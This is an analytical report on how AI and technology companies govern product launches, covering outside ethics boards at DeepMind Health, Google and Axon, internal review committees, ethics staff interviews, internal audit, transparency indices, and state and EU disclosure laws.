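In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles for health technology companies that went beyond legal requirements, covering matters such as privacy, reasonable profits and fair competition. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them. In response to the panel's 2017 criticism of its public engagement, the company had also set up a group of more than 50 patients and carers. The panel praised this but pointed out that DeepMind paid the group in shop vouchers, which put the poorest members at a disadvantage.

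The reviewers' main worry was Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. They asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or whether a new chief executive could drop its commitments. DeepMind had promised on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but a breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel considered the cloud secure, but it wanted DeepMind to explain exactly what the promise meant. It also urged the company to find ways to make its public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

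In 2017 the panel's reviewers said that unpaid work was unsustainable and that any payment should come with a more independent way of choosing members. By 2018 they had agreed to £6,157 a year each, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision on new appointments. Reviewers would serve for one year at first, and would give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Advance notice is reasonable because it lets a company correct factual errors. The short terms are more worrying for the panel's independence, since a reviewer who wanted to stay would need to keep a good relationship with the company.

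Five months after the second report, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google, but did not mention the panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent* reports the explanation that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, which was now joining a global one. That describes the reorganisation accurately but does not explain why Google could not keep the panel for its work with British hospitals. According to Medical Device Network, Google announced no plans to create a similar panel or to publish its NHS contracts, as DeepMind had done.

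The reviewers had asked whether DeepMind Health would keep its voluntary commitments if its owner decided otherwise. Their own panel ended when Google moved the unit, though nothing suggests that Google did this to get rid of its critics.

Huppert also found that the reviewers' freedom to publish limited what they could learn. DeepMind could tell them about its own work, but not about Alphabet plans covered by confidentiality agreements they had not signed. As a result, they knew least about Alphabet, the company that concerned them most. A board might do better to let members sign narrow agreements for particular secrets, as long as they could still publish their conclusions.

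### Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council

Google announced its own council of outsiders on 26 March 2019, four months after the Streams decision. Walker assigned it the hardest questions raised by Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, a much broader subject than the health panel's. But the council's eight members were to meet only four times that year.

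The council was weaker in other ways. Its purpose was to offer "diverse perspectives", and Google did not promise to follow its advice or even reply to it. Members could share general lessons from their work, but Google would publish the report on their discussions. Google's announcement did not mention a budget for hiring experts or a right to inspect projects. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in AI Business's *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*, called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position".

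Google closed its AI ethics council on 4 April 2019, before it had met, as AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google’s AI Ethics Panel* (2019) noted. Google employees had objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. About 2,300 of them signed a petition for her removal, in which the organisers called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", Common Dreams (2019) reported. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived the argument over military AI that had started with Project Maven. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat.

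Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on the council, thought Google had lost something useful. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, Bryson (2019) writes that the members were going to spend their entire first meeting looking for faults in a draft policy on face recognition that Google had written internally. Outsiders could therefore have influenced the policy before it took effect. KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that she also saw value in political diversity and rejected the idea that the council was only for show.

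The dispute was over the members' purpose. If Google wanted a range of political views, including a prominent conservative made sense, because conservatives also use its products and live under the laws that govern those products. If it wanted people to judge whether a system would treat vulnerable groups fairly, employees could reasonably object to someone they considered hostile to some of those groups. Google's announcement supported both readings, since it described the members as experts and also praised their diverse perspectives.

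One expert who commented in MIT Technology Review criticised the whole format because serving on an ethics board is nobody's day job, and infrequent, high-level talks can easily become cover for the company. Another, Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington, wanted companies to give more power to employees who stand up for vulnerable groups. Google's staff had shown more power than the council by getting it closed in nine days, which its members had no means of preventing. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

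### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon set up its board in 2018 with experts in areas such as law, computer science, civil liberties and policing. Unlike Google's council, it lasted long enough to give advice, some of which the company followed and some of which it ignored.

In June 2019 the board published its first report, on face recognition in body cameras. It concluded that the technology was not yet reliable enough for police to use, and that it should at least become far more accurate and work equally well for people of different races and genders. The members also thought communities should have a say before their police adopted it. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, accepted the advice and said the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras for the time being.

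This was a success for a board without a veto, although Axon had no such product on the market to withdraw. The decision was also temporary. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that compared people's faces with a watch list. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who had served on the board, worried that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate or expert scrutiny.

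The board's other major dispute with Axon was over a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company consulted the board about the trial for more than a year. The argument for it was that an officer might use the drone instead of a gun. In the spring of 2022, the board voted eight to four against the trial.

On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings. The board had rejected a limited trial of the drones by trained police officers, and Axon now proposed to put them in schools, with cameras to help operators find an attacker.

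Smith argued that the usual responses to mass shootings had failed and that a remotely operated drone might disable an attacker in under a minute without killing anyone. After the shooting in Uvalde, he felt he should make the idea public immediately. When critics objected, he described it as the start of a conversation about a product still far from ready, and within days he paused the project.

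Nine board members resigned that week. In a joint statement, they said they had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to hold back, and that the company seemed to be exploiting the recent shootings. They saw no realistic chance that the drones would solve the problem of such shootings, and they feared constant surveillance of schoolchildren. They no longer trusted Axon to be a responsible partner. Smith regretted that they had left before the company could answer their technical questions.

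Smith had some reasonable points: the board's vote was only advisory, a third of its members had supported the trial, and announcing an idea is very different from arming a drone in a school. But he had consulted the board for a year on a cautious version, then publicly proposed a much riskier one without giving the board time to review it properly. If the emergency justified skipping the board, Axon could skip it whenever a decision seemed urgent enough.

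Axon later created an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which includes academics and community leaders. Like Axon's earlier AI ethics board, the council only gives advice, so chief executive Rick Smith could again act against its members' advice.

### Public reasons, resignations and survival

The outside members' most useful contribution was publishing their reasons. A city council deciding whether to buy face recognition could use the Axon board's criteria, and a hospital could read the security analysts' findings on Streams before signing a contract. People outside Google DeepMind have no comparable account of the advice its Responsibility and Safety Council gives on a new model. Publication also exposes the reviewers to criticism, such as medConfidential's challenge to the DeepMind panel's report.

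Outsiders can also resign publicly without losing their main job. By resigning, most of Axon's advisers showed customers and reporters that they had lost confidence in the company, but they left at about the same time as the public outcry and Smith's pause, so it is hard to say how much the resignations contributed. Members can also use this form of protest only once. Axon's critics gave up their early access to its plans, and the three members who stayed could no longer outvote anyone on their behalf.

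A veto would have changed the drone case more than the others. Axon's members had studied a specific proposal and voted on it, so a binding vote would have stopped the police trial. Google's council had no project to review, and DeepMind's reviewers began work after the hospital had transferred the records.

None of the boards could stop its company from closing it, either. Unlike OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust, they had no place in the company's legal structure. A company that does not want to give outsiders a veto could still give them a contract that guarantees several years of funding, a say in choosing their successors, and the right to publish a final report if the company closes the board. With such a contract, DeepMind's panel would have had the money and authority to examine the move to Google, the decision that worried it most.

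## Who can stop a project, and whom the reviewers answer to

The boards of outsiders could speak freely but had no power to stop a project. Some committees of insiders did turn projects down, although their members worked for the company that wanted the business. The table below compares the review bodies' authority and independence. "On paper" is the most power a body has according to public documents, and "in practice" is the most power it has reportedly used. "Unknown" means that public accounts are inconclusive.

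| Review body | Authority on paper | Authority in practice | Who can overrule it | Whom it answers to | What must go to it | Outside members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's central reviewers, to 2024 | Refuse unless overruled | Impose conditions; on Bard, advise | Executive council | Compliance office from 2022 | Sensitive topics; otherwise mostly voluntary | None |
| Google Cloud's deal committee | Refuse unless overruled | Refuse (lending deals) | Unknown | Unknown; its members are senior executives | Custom AI deals | None reported |
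| Google's review of research papers | Unknown | Refuse ("Stochastic Parrots") | Unknown | Research executives | Every paper | None reported |
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Varies by document, from advise to refuse | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Major models; otherwise unknown | None |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review | Impose conditions | Impose conditions | Senior leaders in the hardest cases; otherwise unknown | Office of Responsible AI | Any use that meets a trigger | None reported |
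| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Unknown | Chief executive or a delegate | Company leadership | Unclear; since 2026 cases "may" go to it | None reported |
| OpenAI's board committee | Refuse finally | Unknown | No company executive | OpenAI Foundation | Major model releases | Yes, including the chair |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, 2025 rules | Refuse; the chief executive must also approve | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Models covered by the policy | None |
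| Facebook's research review group, 2016 | Refuse; any member can block | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sensitive studies, and others that a research lead sends | None |
| Meta's product risk review, from 2025 | Impose conditions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | New and changed products | None |
| DeepMind Health's panel | Advise | Advise | The company | Nobody; it reported to the public | Nothing; it chose its own subjects | All |
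| Google's 2019 advisory council | Advise | None; it never met | Google | Google | Whatever Google chose | All |
| Axon's ethics board, to 2022 | Advise | Advise | Chief executive | Unknown | Unknown | All |

The clearest refusals came from senior executives. Four of them had to agree on each Google Cloud deal, the executive council settled the facial recognition case, and two research executives made the final decision on "Stochastic Parrots". A sales manager cannot easily appeal to anyone above them. But these executives also have to care about revenue, so they refuse when they are persuaded themselves. Google's lending decisions are good evidence of the committee's judgement but much weaker evidence that a junior reviewer could have won an argument with the sales staff.

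OpenAI's board committee is the only body in the table that both has outside members and can stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. It has that power partly because two state attorneys general insisted on conditions. Plausibly, companies rarely give outsiders a veto unless someone with power over the company asks for it, though this is only one example.

The column on overruling has the most important gaps. At most of these companies, outsiders cannot tell what happens when a vice president approves a project that a reviewer has rejected, and some of the employees involved may not know either.

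### What ethics staff say about their power

Three interview studies help explain why reviewers without senior support have so little power. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, combined fieldwork in the technology industry with interviews of 17 people from well-known companies that each had more than 1,000 employees. They call these people "ethics owners" because, in corporate jargon, a project's owner is the person who makes sure it gets done across the company. Most led teams and had some responsibility for ethics as part of their job.

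The ethics owners worked among colleagues who tended to believe that talented engineers make good decisions, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best products. These beliefs favour reviews that let engineers decide whether a possible harm is realistic, treat ethics as a technical problem that a checklist can solve, and are expected to pay for themselves. One research leader said that when a review seems to add nothing, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

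The ethics owners were also unsure whom to report to. The options included an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technology officer, and an outward-facing one, such as the top lawyer. A chief technology officer can order engineers to change a product but also wants them to finish it. A lawyer is less involved in the product but may care most about the company's liability. Google chose the outward-facing option when it moved reviewers into compliance in 2022 and responsibility staff into global affairs in 2026.

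Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Their jobs ranged from engineering to law and human resources, and 21 worked in the United States. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. Most often, their organisations acted only after bad press or pressure from regulators, and nobody was clearly accountable for the work. Several interviewees said their own seniority was why colleagues listened to their concerns. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems but could not convey them, because "more senior people are making the decisions".

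*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics workers found most product teams friendly but lacked the authority to demand changes before a launch, and they often had no budget of their own. Product managers controlled the schedule and the money, so an ethics worker who wanted a team to relabel its data might have to persuade the team to pay for the work.

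Reorganisations made this harder, because staff without formal power depend on people they know. One intern had three bosses in three months. A worker who spends a year winning over a product manager has to start again when that manager moves. Google's split of its Responsible Innovation team and the later transfer out of DeepMind could have had the same effect, even if every reviewer kept a job.

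Objecting could also be risky. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave left a company where he had started the ethics work. He expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch one day, and he had no protection if he did. Other interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

These are small studies, and none used a random sample. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Those who declined may have had worse experiences, or nothing to complain about. The interviewers also heard mainly from people who raise objections, and a product manager sometimes has good reason to reject an objection. Ali and colleagues did speak to a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He reasonably argued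 that a small team could not keep auditing every product. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

Still, three groups of researchers interviewed different people in different years and heard similar accounts. Ali and colleagues also cite a survey consistent with these accounts, in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that nobody carried out. That figure may overstate the problem, because it would include an auditor who had only one recommendation out of fifty ignored.

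In the studies, when ethics workers suggested a fairness test, engineers would ask what score they had to reach, and there was often no clear answer. That may have changed since the studies came out, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published frontier safety frameworks, and a reviewer of an advanced model can now point to a written threshold. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical suggests that such thresholds can make a difference. But the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring reportedly went unheeded were in much the same position as the workers interviewed for the studies.

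### Reviewers inside and outside product teams

A reviewer who works inside a product team hears about a feature while it is still being planned. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well at that stage, because a suggestion could still change the design. But teams often came to the ethics workers after training a model, just before release, when the same suggestion would delay the launch. Reviewers also often need the product team's help, because the team understands the model best, and an insider knows whom to ask.

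Trust also matters. To build it, one woman learned each team's jargon, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and offered to help the team make a better product. This approach works when a harm is also a product defect. For example, fixing a voice assistant that fails to understand people with certain accents helps those people and wins customers.

The approach fails when the same feature causes the harm and makes the money. An intern at a company that depended on users' attention had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Staff in product teams told Rakova and colleagues that they had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers. A reviewer whose success depends on those numbers will find it hard to recommend a change that makes them worse.

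In principle, reviewers who work outside the product team can reject a project without hurting their own results. But if they remain junior, moving them to another department does not remove the pressure to approve. The two people who recommended blocking Bard worked outside the product team, and Google launched it anyway. Separate reviewers also depend on product teams to bring them cases and explain the technology. If they see a product only in the last week before launch, they can either approve something they barely understand or delay everyone else.

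The interviews therefore support using both embedded and separate reviewers, although none of the three studies compared the two arrangements directly. A reviewer inside the team can find problems early and help fix them, and a separate person with the power to refuse should then make the decision. The embedded reviewer's pay and promotion should also depend on someone outside the product, since otherwise the reviewer is unlikely to be fully honest about its problems. Microsoft's champions and central office would fit this arrangement if the office can stop a launch, which is unclear.

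### Why a low refusal rate proves little

Few companies disclose enough to show how often their reviewers refuse a project. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch. As a result, other companies learn from public scandals but hear little about the reviews that prevented one. Even if a company published its refusal rate, the figure could be a misleading way to judge its reviewers.

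Suppose two companies each plan 110 projects, 30 of which would cause serious harm if released as first planned. Each company submits 100 projects for review and refuses two. The figures in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 110 | 110 |
| Harmful as first planned | 30 | 30 |
| Dropped before submission | 10, all harmful | 10, none harmful |
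| Submitted for review | 100, of which 20 harmful | 100, of which 30 harmful |
| Refused | 2 harmful | 2 harmful |
| Made safe through changes | 16 | 3 |
| Released while still harmful | 2 | 25 |

Both companies have a refusal rate of 2%. At Company A, teams ask a reviewer for advice early and give up their ten worst ideas before filling in a form. The reviewers then help the teams fix most of the remaining problems. At Company B, teams drop ten harmless projects because they would not make money, and the reviewers approve nearly everything else. Company A releases 2 of its 30 harmful projects without fixing them, and Company B releases 25.

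A higher refusal rate could mean that reviewers are strict, that teams submit careless proposals, or that managers send in hopeless projects to make the process look tough. Managers are more likely to do this if the company has promised to meet a refusal target.

Company B's reviewers could lower their standards over time even if they are diligent and honest. Metcalf and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986. She found that engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures responsibly but had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Reviewers who rely on precedent could make the same mistake. If each chatbot they approve is slightly riskier than the last, after ten approvals they may accept a product they would have refused at the start.

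The best way to tell the two companies apart is to check what they approved. Each released 98 projects. If independent experts examined 20 random projects from each company and recognised every harmful one, they would expect to find about five at Company B and would most likely find none at Company A. This takes far less work than repeating every review, but the experts need access to the projects and must not work for the reviewers they are checking.

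### Giving an ethics board more power

Schuett and colleagues set out options for a company that wants a stronger ethics board. To keep executives from overruling reviewers, for example, the company could sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding unless the company's directors overrule them by the same majority. If seven of the ethics board's ten members voted to stop a launch, 70% of the directors would have to vote to let it go ahead. The chief executive could no longer settle the matter privately, and each director would have to take a position.

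Under such a contract, for example, Axon could not have run the drone trial that its ethics board had rejected unless two-thirds of the directors voted for it. The contract would matter less in a company whose directors always support the chief executive. It should also specify which projects the company must submit for review.

A company that pays its reviewers every year can also threaten to stop paying them. Meta's Oversight Board gets its money through a trust that Meta funded several years in advance, with a budget of $20 million a year. A trust could have kept DeepMind Health's panel going for a while after Google took over the unit, although Google could still have refused to show the panel anything.

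Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. This might have prevented the dispute that ended Google's 2019 council. Letting the board choose its later members protects it from a company that wants friendlier ones, but a group that picks its own members can also become closed and hard to correct. The paper briefly suggests a central organisation to oversee several ethics boards, which would help with that problem but add another committee.

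The biggest drawback of a board is probably the time it requires. Axon's former board had two official meetings a year, and each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. Two meetings may be enough to consider one drone, but they are hardly enough to examine the test results for a series of advanced models. Full-time members could do it, but people with the right knowledge are scarce and often have other work. Staff may also check a model less carefully because they expect the board to catch mistakes. Schuett and colleagues therefore see a board as an extra layer of protection, and they expect many companies to oppose giving one binding powers.

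Others would give more people the power to refuse. At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early results, 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to internal committees and outside investors, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants chose to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so they may have thought less about the downsides of stopping useful work.

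Adding vetoes quickly increases the share of good projects that a company blocks by mistake. Suppose five people or committees each hold a veto, and each wrongly blocks 5% of good projects, independently of the others. The chance that a good project passes all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the company would lose nearly a quarter of its good projects. Some of those might be medical tools or security fixes. One well-informed body with a clear right to refuse would probably do better, as long as any employee can bring it a case.

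### What internal audit could add

Another weakness is that directors often know only what executives tell them. Internal audit would address this. In large companies, an internal audit team independent of senior management checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers of advanced AI should have such a team too, and says that none seemed to have one.

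A common model of risk management has three "lines". In an AI launch, the product team is the first line and manages the risks of its own work. Specialists such as safety reviewers are the second, and they help the team and challenge it. Internal auditors are the third. They check whether the team and the reviewers followed the company's rules, but they do not approve the launch.

Suppose a safety framework forbids the release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate, because a pause would be very expensive. An auditor could attend the meetings, interview the staff and read the documents to see whether the staff examined the evidence or only completed the form. The auditor could also recheck a sample of approved projects, which would distinguish Company A from Company B.

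An auditor who compared the list of tests with the list of approvals might have told OpenAI's directors sooner about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, but would have needed records from Microsoft. Schuett is cautious about saying how much an audit team would have changed in the crisis over Sam Altman's dismissal. He also suggests that employees could take concerns to internal auditors, who can handle secret information and go straight to the board. The OpenAI staff who worried about monitoring might have used this route before the attack on Hugging Face.

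An auditor is little use to directors who do not want to act. Senior managers can also influence an audit team informally, for example through friendships or future jobs. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. Audits also take time. Schuett thinks that if an audit had found serious flaws in the risk assessment for GPT-4, the release could have been delayed by further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would be worthwhile because it could protect the company from an expensive mistake. Research in other industries links internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because better-run companies are more likely to set up good audit teams.

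*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the expense and delay of auditing a model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. Auditing a model is expensive and can delay a release, because it needs scarce specialists and its results go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. Auditing governance means checking who can approve a launch, how disputes reach senior people and who can override a decision. It costs less, causes less delay and stays valid for longer. These ratings are based on judgement, not on trial audits.

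On those estimates, the cheapest kind of audit could fill many of the unknown cells in the table of review bodies, at least for the directors. For every launch in the past year, an auditor could record what the reviewers recommended and who, if anyone, overruled them. A company that audited only once a year would still be slow to notice problems. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three or more could appear between annual audits. They suggest more frequent checks where things change quickly, though each check interrupts the staff who work on making the models safe.

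They also consider whether an outside firm or an in-house team should do the work. An outside firm is more independent but may get less access to secret material, and sharing such material with it creates a security risk. An in-house team avoids much of that risk but is easier for managers to influence. A company could combine the two by employing a chief auditor who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs.

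AI companies have some reason to consider an audit team now. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Companies can choose who does the checking, and an audit team would be one way to comply. It would be most useful in a company that had already written down whose decision stands when a reviewer and an executive disagree. Without that rule, the auditors could report that an executive had ignored a reviewer, but not whether the executive was entitled to.

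## What outsiders can learn about the decisions

A company's directors would get reports from an internal auditor, but outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, what courts and regulators obtain, and what employees reveal.

### Where the evidence came from

| Route | What outsiders learned from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports, speeches and interviews | Refusals, such as Google's lending deals and Microsoft's police request | The company picks the examples |
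| Filings under the OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework | Review procedures, and a year's case count at Microsoft | The form does not ask about outcomes |
| System cards and model cards | Test results and safeguards | Little about who decided, or about models a company drops |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Nothing about any single decision | They cover the management system |
| Court testimony | Two reviews at OpenAI that someone allegedly bypassed | It takes a lawsuit, and often years |
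| Leaks and former staff | The dispute over Bard, edits to Google's research papers, unheeded warnings at OpenAI | Mostly unhappy employees, who seldom have the whole file |
| Outside board members | The dispute over Axon's Taser drones, the security of DeepMind's Streams app | Few companies have them |

Companies disclosed most of the known refusals themselves. Other people revealed the overrulings and bypassed reviews: employees in Google's case, witnesses and reporters in OpenAI's, and departing board members in Axon's. Refusals make a company look careful, so it has more reason to disclose them than overrulings, which make it look reckless. Anyone who read only the official reports would conclude that AI companies sometimes reject their own projects and never overrule their reviewers.

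It is therefore hard to judge a company with no known scandals. OpenAI's history looks worse than Anthropic's partly because Elon Musk sued OpenAI and its former executives testified under oath. The cases include no bypassed review at Anthropic, but there is also no court testimony about its releases among them.

Leaks usually reveal decisions sooner than lawsuits do. Reporters described the dispute over Bard within weeks of the launch, whereas Mira Murati testified in May 2026 about a model that OpenAI had released in 2023. Testimony is often more reliable than a leak, because a witness can face prosecution for lying and the other side's lawyers can challenge her account.

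Every company that takes part in the Hiroshima framework, which the OECD runs for the G7 countries, answers the same questions. Microsoft and Google filed answers in April 2025. The eight questions on governance cover matters such as staff training, incidents and technical standards, but not how often reviewers refused a project or executives overruled them. Microsoft volunteered that its employees submitted 396 Sensitive Uses cases in 2024, and said it did not consider a rising count a success in itself. Google wrote that decisions by DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases", which is as vague as the Gemini 2.5 paper. The OECD could learn much more by adding a question about the outcomes of reviews.

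Microsoft's filing also describes its review of Copilot Voice, which lets people talk to the company's AI assistant. The reviewers helped design tests of whether the product could mimic a real person's voice. The product team then added a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices the product offers. As with Copilot Cowork, readers cannot tell whether the review led to the check.

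Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace are certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that Google helped to develop. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and checks through which an organisation controls its AI work. Certification is some evidence, beyond the company's own word, that Google has such a system. But a company whose procedures let executives overrule reviewers could in principle do so at every launch and keep its certificate.

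Cards are more informative about the product than about the decision to launch it. Since January 2026 Microsoft has published 20 cards for applications and platforms. They describe what the technology can do, its limits and its safeguards. A hospital choosing software may need this information, but it would not learn from a card whether a reviewer had wanted another month of tests.

### What the independent scores measure

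The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

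| Company | Overall score (highest possible 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ |

The experts' comments are more useful than the grades for finding out who can stop a launch. They objected that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends removing that power. It also recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, because it is unclear which internal body could halt a launch without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework specifies no board power over releases, and xAI's does not define who makes the decision.

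These findings match what the companies' own documents suggest, but this is only weak confirmation because the experts relied mainly on the same kinds of documents. The institute could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. It also acknowledges that a company with poor safety practices is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little.

The governance grade is also narrow. Three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. Anthropic's B therefore depends a good deal on how it treats employees who report problems. This matters, but a company could treat them well and still let its chief executive overrule every reviewer. Governance makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so raising Google DeepMind's governance grade from C- to B would raise its overall score by only about 0.2.

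Another indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute that publishes the index also organised that statement, so a company gets credit partly for agreeing with the institute.

Companies also choose how much to tell the institute. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five also took part in the survey for the previous edition. xAI failed to answer in 2026 for the first time since the first edition. Microsoft is not among the nine companies, so the index can't be used to check its Sensitive Uses program.

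*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies, so its average is not directly comparable with the 2024 average.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index attributes this to companies wanting to avoid a bad score but gaining little from a very good one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures effort. It also covers much more than internal review, so a company could earn points for excellent information about its training data while publishing nothing about a disputed launch.

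### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most advanced models, with the heaviest duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and which governance practices ensure that staff carry out these steps. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

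Outsiders therefore learn how the company is supposed to decide, and see some of the evidence, but not what the reviewers recommended. SB 53 may matter more for its effect on the rules themselves, because it gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make vaguer ones. If a company promises in its framework that a safety group will review every major model, skipping a review breaks state law and can lead to a fine. A company that writes only that the group "may" review a model, as OpenAI now does, runs much less of this risk.

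SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel and share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. In the dispute over the monitoring of OpenAI's models, employees could have used such a channel to get their warning past the executives who were in a hurry.

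This protection does not extend to an employee who talks to a reporter, which is how the public learned about the dispute over Bard. The law also would not have covered the substance of that dispute, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about scuba diving is far below that threshold.

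The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for more detail about each release, though mostly in private. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose the most serious risks. The developer must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive information. A developer that drops a model before putting it on the market may never have to write the report.

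Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. These reports could expose a bad decision that led to an incident, but not a case where executives overruled a reviewer and nothing went wrong.

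Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual outside audits from 2028. The Future of Life Institute's experts saw the audits as a real way to hold companies to account, provided that they do not become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor who checked only whether the company had a suitable procedure might miss every case in which the company overruled its reviewers. The privacy assessments that Meta has faced since 2019 have the same limitation. Even a thorough audit would inform the public only if somebody published the relevant findings.

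### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Microsoft was not one of the six. Such an accord lets outsiders learn about a decision only if the auditor may examine the decision and write about it publicly.

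The companies' agreements with individual evaluators are more specific. In September, Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, the non-profit that had already reviewed some of the company's risk reports, had begun work with "employee-like access".

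Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They cannot see customer data, model designs or legally privileged material. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly object to them without revealing the redacted text.

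These terms are good for exposing a disputed launch. If METR discovered that Anthropic had released a model over the Responsible Scaling Officer's objection, it could presumably report this as a finding about the company's practices. If Anthropic redacted the technical reason for the objection, METR could say that it disagreed, and readers would at least know that the company was hiding something METR considered important.

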